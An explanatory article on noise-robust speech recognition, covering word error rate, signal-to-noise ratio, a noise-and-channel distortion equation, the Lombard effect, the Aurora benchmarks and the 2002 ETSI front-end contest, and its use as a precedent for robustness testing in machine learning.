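# Noise-robust speech recognition as a precedent for testing the robustness of machine-learning systems

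## What makes speech recognition fail in noise, and why do other fields look to it?

Automatic speech recognition is the use of computers to turn speech into text. Dictation programs, voice assistants, automatic captions and telephone menus depend on it. In 1952 a system at Bell Labs recognized the ten digits, spoken by a single speaker, with 97 to 99% accuracy. Current systems get around 2% of words wrong on English audiobooks, but transcribing any speaker in any environment is "still far from solved", according to *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026).

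Speech recognisers fail in noise largely because people use them in cars, kitchens and streets that sound different from the recordings they learned from. Speech researchers have tested recognisers in such conditions for about forty years. *An Overview of Noise-Robust Automatic Speech Recognition* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2014) surveys three decades of methods for coping with noise, a literature of several hundred proposals. Researchers who test image classifiers and other machine-learning systems have since cited this work as a precedent for their own, in good part because a short equation describes how noise changes a recording. An experimenter can therefore add a known amount of noise to a clean recording and count the errors that follow.

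### From sound to words

Sound reaches a recogniser as a list of numbers. A microphone converts changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage 16,000 times a second for most recordings, or 8,000 times a second for telephone speech. A sampled signal can carry frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. Telephone networks pass nothing above 4,000 Hz, so the lower rate loses nothing on a phone line. But a recogniser trained at one rate does not work at the other, so developers who want to transcribe phone calls first have to convert their training recordings to the lower rate.

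The front end, the part of the recogniser that turns sound into numerical features, works on short slices called frames. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the usual method. A 25-millisecond window moves along the signal in 10-millisecond steps, which yields about a hundred overlapping frames for each second of speech. A Fourier transform gives the power at each frequency in a frame. A bank of filters then adds up the power in bands spaced along the mel scale, on which equal steps in pitch sound equally far apart to a listener. A frequency of f hertz corresponds to m = 1127 ln(1 + f/700) mels. The first 1,000 Hz take up 1,000 mels, while the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz takes up fewer than 700, so the bands are narrow at the low frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another.

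Finally, the front end takes the logarithm of the power in each band to produce the log-mel spectrum, typically 80 or 128 numbers per frame. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so if the speaker steps back from the microphone and the power in every band drops to a quarter, every log value falls by 1.39.

Older recognisers also apply a discrete cosine transform to the log-mel values and keep the first dozen results, called cepstral coefficients. These describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips, and leave out the fine ripple from the pitch of the voice. They are also nearly independent of one another, which suited the statistical models of the time. Adding a measure of energy and the rates at which all these values change gives 39 numbers per frame.

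The back end turns features into words. In the classical design, an acoustic model gives the probability of the observed features X if the speaker said the word string W, and a language model gives the probability that anyone would say W. The recogniser outputs the string for which the product p(X|W) × P(W) is largest. Until about 2012 the standard acoustic model was the GMM-HMM, which describes the features of each speech sound with a mixture of Gaussian bell curves (the GMM) and the order of the sounds with a hidden Markov model, a chain of states with a probability for each step from one to the next. Many current systems, including OpenAI's Whisper, replace both models with one large neural network that converts the log-mel spectrum to text. The network learns both which word strings are likely and what they sound like. In either design, when noise makes two word strings match the audio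 about equally well, the recogniser picks the one that is more likely as English, so a wrong transcript can read naturally.

### Counting errors and measuring noise

The standard score is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. To count these errors, a program finds the alignment between the transcript and the spoken words that needs the fewest changes. Jurafsky and Martin work through a line from a phone call, "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night", which has 13 words. The recogniser's version opens with "i got it to the fullest", and "phone upstairs" comes out as "form of stores". The best alignment has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the WER is 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can pass 100%. If a speaker says "yes" and the transcript reads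 "yes it is", the WER is 200%.

Scorers usually clean up both texts before counting, for example by removing fillers such as "um". Without its "um", the sentence above has 12 words and still has ten errors, so the WER becomes 83.3%. Laboratories can compare their figures only if they follow the same rules for this cleanup.

For noise the corresponding number is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to the power of the noise, in decibels:

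SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

Power here is the average of the squared sample values. Suppose the speech samples have a root-mean-square value of 0.2 and the noise samples 0.1. The powers are 0.04 and 0.01, their ratio is 4, and the SNR is 6 dB. Raising the noise to 0.2 lowers the SNR to 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally strong, and raising it to 0.4 lowers the SNR to −6 dB. A single SNR for a whole recording doesn't show how much the ratio varies within it, since the same noise can mask a soft consonant and leave the loud vowel next to it clearly audible.

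### Noise, channel and speaker

Speech researchers call any difference between training and test conditions a mismatch, and they distinguish three sources of it: additive noise, the channel and the speaker. Additive noise is other sound mixed with the speech, such as traffic, a fan or other people talking. The channel is whatever filters the speech on its way to the recogniser, such as a telephone line or a cheap microphone that picks up low frequencies weakly. Speakers differ in accent, dialect, age and manner of talking. A recogniser trained only on adults who speak a standard dialect does badly on children and on regional speech.

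Jurafsky and Martin collect rough word error rates for good systems of 2023 and 2024, which vary widely with conditions. The rate was 1.4% on the easier half of LibriSpeech, a collection of volunteers' audiobook readings, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, 16.2% on interviews with speakers of African American English, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded by distant microphones in real homes. These figures don't isolate the effect of noise. The dinner parties differ from the audiobooks in background sound and microphone distance, but also in having four people chatting instead of one person reading aloud. Even the easier half of LibriSpeech is labelled "clean" because an existing recogniser had lower error rates on its speakers, not because its noise was measured.

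To find out what noise does, an experimenter has to change the noise and hold the speaker, the words and the microphone fixed.

### An equation for noise and channel

Li and colleagues start from a model of the recorded signal, sample by sample:

y[m] = x[m] ∗ h[m] + n[m]

Here x is the clean speech, h the filter that represents the channel, n the noise, and y the recording. The sign ∗ stands for convolution, the operation by which a filter blends each sample with weighted copies of the samples before it. After the Fourier transform, convolution becomes plain multiplication at each frequency. If one also drops a cross-term, the power in the recording is the speech power times the channel's gain, plus the noise power. Write x, h, n and y now for the natural logarithms of those four quantities in one mel band. Factoring out speech times channel and taking the logarithm gives

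y = x + h + log(1 + exp(n − x − h))

Without noise, the last term is zero and y = x + h. A different microphone then shifts every frame in a band by the same amount, and a front end can remove most of the shift by subtracting the band's average over the utterance. Noise can't be corrected this simply, because its effect depends on how loud the speech is at that instant. Setting h = 0 makes this easy to see.

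| Clean speech x | Noise n | Recorded value y |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 25.00 |
| 25 | 25 | 25.69 |
| 15 | 25 | 25.00 |
| 35 | 25 | 35.00 |

Noise with a log power of 5 barely changes speech at 25. When both are at 25, the power doubles, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the recorded value. When speech is at 15 and noise is at 25, the recorded value is almost exactly that of the noise. Noise at 25 therefore compresses quiet speech that ranged from 15 to 25 in the clean recording into values between 25.00 and 25.69, while louder speech from 25 to 35 keeps nearly its whole range.

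These numbers are more extreme than most real cases. One unit of natural-log power is about 4.3 dB, so a gap of 10 units is 43 dB. But even when speech is only 2 units (about 9 dB) below the noise, it raises the recorded value by no more than 0.13.

Li and colleagues simulated the effect on a whole distribution. They drew clean speech values from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and noise values from narrower Gaussians with a standard deviation of 2 and means of 5, 10, 20 and 25. With these settings, about 2.5%, 7%, 31% and 50% of speech values fall below the noise, respectively. At the two lower noise levels, the noisy speech roughly keeps its bell shape. At 20 and 25, it piles up near the noise level with a long tail towards the loud end, so a single Gaussian fits it badly, which was a problem for a generation of recognisers built from Gaussians.

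Noise squeezes feature values together, which does harm in two ways. First, it destroys information. Under noise at 25, clean values of 15 and 20 become 25.00 and 25.01, and because real noise fluctuates by far more than 0.01, the two cannot be told apart within that band. Second, it creates a mismatch, because the sounds that survive have different feature values from those a recogniser trained on clean speech has learned for them. Training on noisy recordings can repair the mismatch but cannot recover what the noise covered, except where other bands, neighbouring frames or the language model allow a good guess.

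The equation can also be used to create noisy speech from clean speech, which made controlled tests possible. An experimenter can add noise at any chosen SNR to a clean recording with a reliable transcript, producing the same sentence from the same speaker in as many conditions as needed.

### What the equation leaves out

The cross-term is the smallest omission. Speech and noise are both waves, so the exact power of their mixture includes a term that depends on the angle between them. Leaving it out is correct on average but not in individual frames. Two waves of equal power can combine to anything from zero to four times the power of either, while the simple equation always gives twice. Summing the many frequencies within a mel band averages out much of this error. Li and colleagues nevertheless count the missing term among the reasons why speech enhancement, the removal of noise from the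 signal or its features before recognition, works less well at SNRs around 0 dB. They also report that the term matters more as noise estimates improve. With a crude estimate, other errors dominate.

Reverberation is a more serious gap. Multiplication at each frequency is a good approximation only if the channel's filter is much shorter than the analysis window, which is about 25 milliseconds. A microphone's response is usually short enough, but a room's reverberation typically lasts much longer than the window. Sound from one frame then spills into later frames, and the recorded spectrum no longer depends on the current frame alone. The 2014 overview leaves out reverberation for this reason. It also assumes that noise changes more slowly than speech, so it mostly sets aside music and competing talkers, which are common in a kitchen.

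The equation also treats the speech x as independent of the noise, but people speak differently in noise. They involuntarily raise their voices, lengthen their vowels and shift energy towards higher frequencies. This is called the Lombard effect, after Étienne Lombard, who first described it in 1909. Human listeners find such speech easier to follow in noise than ordinary speech, even when both are played at the same volume.

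Marxer, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of the Lombard effect on audio and visual speech*, measured how the effect changes recognisers' accuracy. They recorded 54 people reading 50 short sentences each, once in quiet and once with noise at 80 dB in their headphones. The talkers spoke 6.5 dB louder in noise on average, with individual averages ranging from 3 to 13 dB. The researchers then added noise to the recordings and trained a separate GMM-HMM recogniser for each noise level. Each sentence contained two key words, a letter and a digit, and the table gives the percentage of these that the recognisers got right. The column headings are the SNR of the ordinary speech at each noise level.

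| Test speech | Training speech | −9 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 64.5% | 85.6% |
| Lombard | Ordinary | 42.9% | 64.6% |
| Lombard, turned down to ordinary level | Ordinary | 60.2% | 75.7% |
| Lombard | Lombard | 80.2% | 88.3% |
| Lombard, turned down to ordinary level | Lombard, turned down likewise | 71.0% | 82.0% |

In the second row, accuracy fell by more than 20 points even though the speech was louder over the same noise, which gave it a better SNR and left less of it masked. Marxer and colleagues explain that the recognisers could not use the extra detail because their training recordings had never contained it. This is mismatch with hardly any loss of information, and turning the Lombard speech down helped even though the noise then masked more of it. Recognisers trained on Lombard speech did better than the ordinary-speech baseline, by nearly 16 points at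 −9 dB.

The experiment is narrow. The sentences follow a fixed six-word pattern, and a recogniser trained at a single noise level is unusually sensitive to changes in loudness. The study predicts that mismatch would do more damage with larger vocabularies. Still, the direction of the result seems solid, and it matters for every test that mixes noise into speech recorded in a quiet studio. Such a test leaves out a mismatch that real users introduce, which makes the recogniser look better, and the extra clarity of their raised voices, which makes it look worse. The second effect can be large. Ordinary conversation runs at about 70 dB, so an 80 dB background would put it at an SNR of −10 dB, but the raised voices in this study would bring it to between −7 and +3 dB, depending on the person.

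No equation of this kind exists for differences between speakers. With noise, a researcher can measure how far a processed recording is from the same utterance without the noise. Li and colleagues note that training methods that remove noise therefore have clean speech as a "golden" target, whereas methods that remove speaker differences have no golden speaker. A Glaswegian accent, for example, can't be described as a Californian accent with something added. Nor could anyone compute a particular person's Lombard speech from their ordinary speech, since people vary too much in how they respond to noise. A researcher who wants to know how a recogniser performs on other speakers has to record them.

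### Why other fields cite speech research

In image recognition, most work on robustness in the 2010s dealt with adversarial inputs, which are pictures that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Many papers used "robustness" to mean only resistance to such inputs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) instead measures how well classifiers cope with common corruptions such as fog, blur, sensor noise and compression, which occur without anyone intending to cause an error. Its test, ImageNet-C, applies such corruptions to photographs from a standard collection.

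They defined the difference formally. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy under the worst small change that anyone could tailor to it. Corruption robustness is its average accuracy over corruptions that occur in the world and do not depend on the classifier, ideally weighted by how often they occur. They pointed to speech recognition as an established field that already focused on corruption robustness. Citing the 2014 overview, they noted that speech researchers concentrate more on street noise, background chatter and wind than on adversarial audio, because the everyday corruptions are "ever-present and unsolved". They also noted that speech researchers have shared datasets of noisy test audio and have made recognisers more robust by standardising the statistics of the input, for example by subtracting the average from each band.

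The parallel between speech and images is close when the physics is similar. A program can add traffic noise to a clean recording, or fog to a clean photograph, without changing the right answer. The parallel is weaker for changes that no equation describes in either field. For example, a photograph of an unfamiliar breed of dog is more like speech in an unfamiliar accent than speech in noise.

Speech recognition was also an example in a paper published three years earlier on the risks of machine learning in general. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems, including distributional change, a mismatch between the data a system is trained on and the data it meets in use. Its leading machine example was a speech system trained on clean speech, which would perform very poorly on noisy speech "yet often be highly confident in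 its erroneous ...". The paper gave no error rates for this claim, which rested on what some of the researchers had seen while training recognisers. Dario Amodei had worked on speech, among other things, at Baidu and Google. In an interview with Conn (2016), *Transcript*, he said that recognisers did very well on unaccented American speakers against a clean background and terribly on noisy or accented speech, and that such brittleness was among the things that had drawn him to safety research. He grouped noise with accent, although only noise has an equation describing its effect on speech.

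*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also shows why it is hard to train a system on clean speech and then use it in noise. One textbook remedy is to weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the distribution of the training data and p* is that of the data in use, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. This works when the two distributions overlap. Recordings from a quiet studio contain almost nothing that resembles speech in a moving car, so the weights become extremely large and there is nothing useful to reweight. Developers must instead collect noisy data, create it artificially, or correct for the noise with an equation such as the one above.

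The 2016 paper set two requirements for a system given unfamiliar data. It should often still perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Word error rate (WER), the score speech researchers have used to compare systems, measures only the first. A recogniser that flags the words it is unsure of gets the same WER as one that makes the same errors with full confidence.

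## How were the standard noise tests built?

For years, speech researchers built their own tests by adding noise to clean recordings. Li and colleagues recall that it was very hard to tell which method was better, because different groups evaluated on different data. For example, if one laboratory halved its errors on spoken digits in factory noise and another cut its errors on dictation in a car by a third, nobody could rank the two methods.

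Droppo and Acero's *Environmental Robustness* describes NOISEX-92, a pair of CD-ROMs that gave everyone the same recordings of babble (many people talking at once), factory machinery, an F-16 jet, an M109 tank and a machine gun. But each laboratory still chose its own speech, noise levels and recogniser.

Test results depended heavily on the choice of recogniser. In 1994 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had three laboratories transcribe the same read newspaper sentences with car noise added, each using its own recogniser. Parihar (2003), in *Performance Analysis of Advanced Front Ends on the Aurora Large Vocabulary Evaluation*, gives the word error rate at the strongest noise, a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB.

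| Condition | Cambridge | IBM | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 7.2% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| 10 dB, no compensation for noise | 84.7% | 77.4% | 35.4% |
| 10 dB, with compensation | 19.8% | 12.8% | 12.2% |

SRI finished with the lowest error rate, but its recogniser made fewer than half as many errors as the other two even before noise compensation. IBM's compensation removed 83% of its recogniser's errors, and SRI's removed 66%. These scores don't show whether SRI had a better compensation method or a recogniser that needed less compensation.

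DARPA followed with SPINE (Speech in Noisy Environments) in 2000 and 2001. Pairs of people talked over military-style handsets in simulated background noise while playing a game much like Battleship. The spontaneous speech made the test realistic, but Fujimoto, Takeda and Nakamura (2006), in *CENSREC-3*, call the task quite specialised and a little difficult to handle. Most researchers settled on a series of tests called Aurora, which began as a way to choose software for mobile phones.

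### Aurora 2: digits at seven noise levels

Around 2000, phones lacked the computing power to recognise more than a few words. A phone could send the caller's voice to a server, but compression and transmission errors on the mobile network damaged the sound. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) preferred to have the phone run the front end and send only the features, at 4,800 bits per second, to a server that would run the back end. Phones and servers from different companies would need the same front end to work together, so ETSI had to pick one.

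Contestants in these tests could change the front end, but everyone used the same back end. Droppo, Deng and Acero explain in *Evaluation of SPLICE* that with a constant back end, any gain in accuracy must come from the front end.

Günter Hirsch of Ericsson and David Pearce of Motorola presented Aurora 2 in 2000. They started from about 13 hours of recordings of men, women and children reading strings of English digits for Texas Instruments (Leonard and Doddington, 1993, *TIDIGITS*). The best recognisers got about 0.2% of the words wrong in the original studio quality, so almost every error on the noisy version comes from what the experimenters did to the sound.

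They reduced the sampling rate to 8,000 Hz and applied a filter that imitates a telephone, passing frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz evenly. Then they added noise from eight sources: a suburban train, a crowd of talkers, a car, an exhibition hall, a restaurant, a street, an airport and a railway station. The test speech comes without added noise and at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5 dB, so a researcher can plot the error rate against the noise level.

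Aurora 2 has two training sets. The clean set contains 8,440 utterances with no noise added. The multi-condition set contains the same utterances divided among 17 conditions, which are no added noise and four of the noises at four levels each. Because the speakers and words are identical, a difference in score between recognizers trained on the two sets shows the effect of training with noise.

There are three test sets:

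- Set A uses the four noises from the multi-condition training set.
- Set B uses the four noises that are missing from it.
- Set C uses the train and the street, one noise from each group, and passes the speech through a different telephone filter, so that the channel differs from the one in training.

According to ISLRN's *AURORA Project Database 2.0*, an entry in a registry of language data, the second version added sets B and C and the clean training set. That version also changed the babble noise, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

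ETSI first used Aurora 2 to compare two front ends, its own existing standard and the one in HTK, a popular research toolkit. Both compute the cepstral coefficients described earlier. With clean training, the ETSI front end got 39.9% of words wrong on set A and the HTK front end 38.9%. With multi-condition training, they got 12.2% and 12.7% wrong, and both did slightly worse on the unseen noises of set B. The two front ends performed about equally, but neither was good enough for a telephone service, so ETSI called for better ones.

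Outside ETSI, researchers did not always use the standard recogniser supplied with Aurora 2. Droppo and Acero recount that many thought it too weak and built stronger ones to show off their methods, so their results were once again not comparable. The remedy was a second official recogniser, with 20 Gaussians for each state of each digit's model. Other groups copied the design of Aurora 2 in other languages. NII's *IPSJ SIG-SLP Speech Recognition Evaluation Environment* lists a Japanese edition with the same number of training utterances, 8,440 from 110 speakers, and 4,004 test utterances from 104 speakers.

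### Scaling a noise to a target level

An SNR of 10 dB can mean different things, depending on how one measures the speech and the noise. Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, sets out the procedure for the Aurora tests:

1. Pass copies of the speech and the noise through the telephone filter.
2. Measure the speech level with a standard telephone-industry method, which counts only the stretches where the person is talking.
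3. Cut a piece of noise as long as the utterance from a random place in a longer recording, and compute its root-mean-square value.
4. Multiply the noise by a factor g and add it to the speech.

The factor follows from the definition of SNR:

g = (speech level / noise level) × 10^(−SNR/20)

If the speech level is 0.2 and the noise level is 0.1, a ratio of 20 dB requires noise a tenth as strong as the speech, or 0.02, so the noise is multiplied by g = 0.2. For 10 dB g is 0.63, for 0 dB it is 2, and for −5 dB it is 3.56. The speech level stays the same, so the versions of an utterance differ only in the noise, except at −5 dB, where some sums of speech and noise were too large for the 16-bit numbers that store the samples and Hirsch had to turn the speech down.

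The filter in step 1 matters most for cars, because their noise is concentrated at low frequencies. Suppose that 90% of a car noise's power lies below 300 Hz, where the telephone passes almost nothing, and that the speech has little power there. A mixture with an SNR of 0 dB over the whole spectrum would then reach the recogniser at about 10 dB. Pauses have a smaller effect. If someone talks for half of a recording, averaging over all of it halves the measured speech power and lowers the apparent SNR by 3 dB. Two laboratories that measured SNR differently could both report 10 dB for mixtures of different difficulty.

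### Cars, newspapers and rooms

For Aurora 3, ETSI used spoken digits recorded in moving cars. The recordings came from SpeechDat-Car, a European collection, and were in Finnish, Italian, Spanish, German and Danish. Two microphones recorded each utterance at once, one near the talker's mouth and a hands-free one further away. An experimenter can't set the signal-to-noise ratio in a real car to a chosen level such as 5 dB, so the designers varied the mismatch between training and test data instead.

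- In the well-matched condition, both training and test data mix the two microphones and all levels of driving noise.
- In the medium-mismatch condition, the recogniser trains on hands-free recordings with little noise and faces hands-free recordings with a lot.
- In the high-mismatch condition, it trains on the close microphone and faces the hands-free one in noise.

Droppo and colleagues report that ETSI's existing front end had error rates of 9.0%, 22.0% and 48.9% in the three test conditions, averaged over the four languages they used (all but Italian). The official overall score weights these conditions at 40%, 35% and 25%, which gives 23.5%. Equal weights would have given 26.6%.

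The official measure of improvement also depends on the order of the calculations. The noise-removal method that Droppo and colleagues tested lowered the overall error rate from 23.5% to 9.8%, a 58% reduction. Their official improvement was 47%, because the scheme computes the percentage gain in each condition and then averages the gains.

Fujimoto and colleagues, a Japanese group, controlled their in-car recording conditions more tightly. They recorded 18 people saying single words under 16 combinations of speed and cabin condition, such as fan on, music on or windows open, and then measured the resulting SNR. At the hands-free microphone, the average fell from 16.8 dB in an idling car to 0.9 dB on an expressway with the windows open. They used real driving to capture the Lombard effect. For safety, they did not ask anyone to speak whole sentences at high speed, so their training data include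 nothing faster than city driving.

Aurora 4 returned to added noise but used a much larger vocabulary of 5,000 words. Its talkers read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* aloud. The recogniser's word list covers every word in the test, so no errors come from words missing from the list. Each talker wore a Sennheiser headset microphone while a second microphone recorded the same words. The second microphone was one of 18 kinds, including desk models, a cordless phone and a speakerphone. Aurora 4 therefore combines artificially added noise with real changes of channel, whereas set C of Aurora 2 imitates a new channel with a filter.

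Hirsch built 14 test sets from 330 utterances by eight speakers. Seven sets use headset recordings and seven use recordings from second microphones. Each group of seven has one set without added noise and six with noise, from a car, a crowd, a restaurant, a street, an airport and a railway station. The signal-to-noise ratio varies at random between 5 and 15 dB from one utterance to the next. The clean training set has 7,138 utterances recorded with the headset. The multi-condition training set has the same number, half from the headset and half from the second microphones, with noise added to three quarters of each half at signal-to-noise ratios between 10 and 20 dB.

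Unlike Aurora 2, Aurora 4 does not test recognizers on unseen types of noise. All six test noises occur in the multi-condition training set, though they are on average 5 dB stronger in the test sets. The noise level also varies randomly within each test set, so a single score no longer shows how errors grow as the noise rises, as it could in Aurora 2.

Aurora 5 returned to digits and simulation, this time to test recognition of speech from a talker some distance from the microphone. ISLRN's *AURORA-5* (2014) describes it as a test of hands-free speech in noisy rooms, with two further conditions that imitate transmission over a mobile network. The earlier Aurora tests had concentrated on additive noise and the frequency response of telephones.

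### The 2002 contest

ETSI used Aurora 4 to judge candidates for its new front end and discussed the results in Stuttgart in February 2002. The goal was 25% fewer word errors than with ETSI's existing standard.

The Institute for Signal and Information Processing at Mississippi State University supplied the common recogniser, a GMM-HMM. *DSR Front End LVCSR Evaluation* (Parihar and Picone, 2001) counts 112 conditions to run, combining seven noise conditions (one without noise), two microphones, two training sets, two sampling rates, and features with and without compression. To make this many runs practical, the institute used 4 Gaussians per state instead of 16, searched fewer alternative transcripts and kept only 166 of the 330 test utterances. With these cuts and ETSI's front end, the error rate on clean speech rose from 8.3% to 14.0%. The institute's results page, *Aurora Evaluations*,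 lists rates as low as 4.4% from other laboratories on the same task. ETSI was therefore comparing front ends on a recogniser much less accurate than the best of its day.

The institute also made recognition easier than it would be for a phone user by trimming the silence around the speech beforehand. Without trimming, a recogniser trained on clean speech mistook noisy pauses for words. In car noise its error rate was 65.2% on the full recordings and 56.6% on the trimmed ones.

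Two groups entered. Qualcomm worked with the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and a university group in Oregon. Their front end filtered out changes in each frequency band that were too slow or too fast to be speech, standardised the average and spread of the features, and used a small neural network to drop stretches without speech. Motorola worked with France Telecom and Alcatel. Their front end estimated the noise and turned down the frequencies where it was strong, in two passes, and then corrected for the microphone.

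The table gives WER averaged over the 14 test sets. The overall score is the average across both training sets and both sampling rates.

| Front end | Clean training, 8 kHz | Clean training, 16 kHz | Multi-condition, 8 kHz | Multi-condition, 16 kHz | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI baseline | 58.1% | 62.2% | 41.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% |
| Qualcomm group | 43.2% | 40.7% | 33.6% | 32.4% | 37.5% |
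| Motorola group | 37.5% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 34.5% |

To meet the goal, an entry needed an error rate of 37.7% or less. The Qualcomm group just met it, with 25% fewer errors than the baseline, and the Motorola group had 31% fewer. Neither would have met it without their gains on the clean training set, because with multi-condition training alone their improvements would have been 18% and 22%. The baseline trained on noisy speech had an error rate of about 40%, slightly lower than the roughly 42% of the Qualcomm front end trained on clean speech.

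The averages also combine results from very different noises. With clean training at 8 kHz and the headset microphone, the Motorola front end had an error rate of 22.1% in car noise and between 36.6% and 43.3% in the other five noises. Car noise is fairly steady, which makes it easier to estimate and remove.

Comparing the two test sets that have no added noise isolates the effect of the microphone. These figures are for training on clean speech at 8 kHz.

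| Front end | Headset microphone, as in training | Second microphone |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI baseline | 15.4% | 36.6% |
| Qualcomm group | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| Motorola group | 14.5% | 24.3% |

Changing the microphone alone more than doubled the baseline's error rate, partly because the baseline did not subtract the average from each feature. The contestants were therefore competing against a front end that lacked a well-known remedy. The Motorola front end still made two thirds more errors on the second microphone than on the headset. In exchange for its robustness, the Qualcomm front end did worse than the baseline on the headset.

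At 16 kHz, changing the microphone hurt the baseline far more, raising its error rate from 14.5% to 53.3%. The headset picks up frequencies above 3,500 Hz better than the second microphones do, and one of those in the test, a telephone handset, limits speech to telephone bandwidth. A recogniser trained on 16 kHz headset recordings had learned to rely on higher frequencies that the other microphones barely picked up.

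ETSI's advanced standard describes the Motorola group's design. Parihar judged the gains large but not "operationally significant". In his comparison, human listeners keep their accuracy down to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 dB, whereas machines' accuracy falls rapidly below 15 dB.

### Did the recogniser decide the ranking?

Fixing the back end removes one source of unfairness but can introduce another, because the best recogniser settings depend on the features. These settings control the balance between the evidence from the sound and the language model, the penalty for extra words, and the number of separate sound models. Nobody had adjusted them for either entry, so the Motorola group might have won only because its features suited the common settings.

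Parihar checked this by tuning the recogniser separately for each front end. He used models trained on clean speech and 330 development utterances of clean speech from the headset, at 8 kHz. Tuning helped both front ends about equally on those utterances. The Qualcomm error rate fell from 16.1% to 14.9% and the Motorola rate from 13.8% to 12.5%.

He then ran all the test sets again at 8 kHz. Motorola's average error rate fell slightly, from 34.7% to 34.1%, but Qualcomm's rose from 38.4% to 40.5%. The Motorola front end had made 9.6% fewer errors than Qualcomm's before, and at 8 kHz it made 15.8% fewer.

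The ranking therefore held, which is what the check was meant to test. The wider gap is weaker evidence because it arose mainly from tuning making the Qualcomm entry worse. Parihar attributes this to the new settings fitting the development recordings too closely. They even raised the Qualcomm error rate from 17.1% to 19.1% on clean headset test speech, the condition he had tuned for. The recogniser also considered more alternative transcripts during tuning than in the final test, which may explain some of the loss. In either case, tuning on quiet speech prepared the recogniser poorly for noise.

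Parihar also tested whether the differences between the entries could be due to chance. He used a matched-pairs test, which compares the errors that two systems make on the same short segments of speech. This removes much of the variation caused by some sentences being harder than others. He counted a difference as real only if chance would produce one that large less than one time in a thousand.

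With clean training and no special tuning, the Motorola front end was significantly better on all 14 test sets. With multi-condition training it was significantly better on only two, street noise on the headset and railway-station noise on the second microphone. Some of the other differences may have been real but too small to detect with 166 utterances.

The official score gave the two training sets equal weight. At 8 kHz the Motorola front end made 13% fewer errors than the Qualcomm one with clean training but only 5% fewer with multi-condition training, so averaging the error rates narrowed its lead to 9.6%. Parihar considered clean training the better measure of a front end's robustness, because the multi-condition set already contains every noise in the test. That is a fair argument if the aim is to measure what a front end can do without help from the training data. But an operator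 who could collect noisy speech would have trained on it, so the 5% figure was more relevant to that operator.

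## Which methods did the 2014 overview compare, and what did it conclude?

Li and colleagues describe training on noisy speech, where it can be collected, as the natural way to deal with noise. But they judge its results unsatisfactory, and most of their overview covers other methods.

### Training on many conditions

Multi-style training, the older name for multi-condition training, comes from an experiment with no noise in the recordings. Lippmann, Martin and Paul (1987), in *Multi-Style Training for Robust Isolated-Word Speech Recognition*, wanted to recognise the speech of people under stress or in loud noise. Nine men said 35 aircraft words, including easily confused ones such as "go", "no" and "oh". They spoke in eight styles, including fast, loud, soft and angry, and also while doing a demanding manual task or hearing noise through earphones. Each man had his own recogniser, trained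 on five recordings of each word. One version was trained on five normal recordings, and the other on one recording each of normal, fast, clear, loud and question-like speech.

Mixed training reduced the average error rate on the five styles in its training set to 4.6%, from 18.4% with normal training. Averaged over normal speech and six conditions that neither training set contained, the rate fell from 20.7% to 9.8%. Variety also helped with unfamiliar conditions, though less. It helped with normal speech because the men's normal speech changed from week to week, and five varied recordings covered those changes better than five similar ones from a single session.

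At the same laboratory, Chen (1987), in *Cepstral Domain Stress Compensation for Robust Speech Recognition*, tried to get this benefit without new recordings. He measured how the average features of loud, soft and shouted speech differed from those of normal speech, and shifted the normal word models by those amounts, using the same shift for every word and talker. Averaged over five styles other than shouting, the error rate was 13.9% with no correction, 9.7% with a single shift, and 5.9% when the normal models ran alongside versions shifted for soft, loud and shouted speech. Running all four sets of models took four times the computation. Multi-style training reached 3.8%, but it used 11 training recordings of each word, compared with five for the normal models.

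Later researchers kept the name and replaced the talking styles with noises. Li and colleagues object that nobody can list in advance every type and level of noise that users will meet, and that a model that has to cover them all becomes too broad. A Gaussian fitted to a vowel in quiet, in traffic and in a restaurant spreads over a wide range of feature values, so it overlaps more with the Gaussians of other sounds.

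Droppo and Acero's results on Aurora 2, the spoken-digit test, show both effects, but they are small compared with the gain from multi-condition training. At an SNR of 5 dB, their recogniser got 61.6% of words wrong after clean training and 10.6% wrong after multi-condition training. Averaged over SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, the multi-condition error rate was 8.6% on the four noises in the training set and 10.2% on the four unseen ones. On speech without added noise, multi-condition training raised the error rate from 0.38% to 0.55%.

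Aurora 2 probably makes multi-condition training look better than it is. Restaurant noise, one of the test noises absent from training, sounds much like the crowd of talkers in the training set, and there are so few digits that their models can broaden without overlapping much.

### Five ways to sort the alternatives

Li and colleagues sort the methods by five properties, and admit that the categories overlap.

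- **Features or model.** A method can change the noisy features so that they resemble the training data, or change the recogniser's model so that it fits the noisy features.
- **Prior knowledge.** Some methods learn in advance, from examples, what noise does to speech. Others use only the recording they have to transcribe.
- **Explicit or implicit distortion model.** Explicit methods use a physical description of how noise and channel alter speech, such as the equation y = x + h + log(1 + exp(n − x − h)). Implicit methods fit a general-purpose correction.
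- **Point estimate or uncertainty.** Most methods pass on a single best guess at the clean speech. A few also pass on how far off that guess may be.
- **Separate or joint training.** In separate training, developers build the recogniser first and add the noise compensation afterwards. In joint training, the training data go through the same compensation as the test data.

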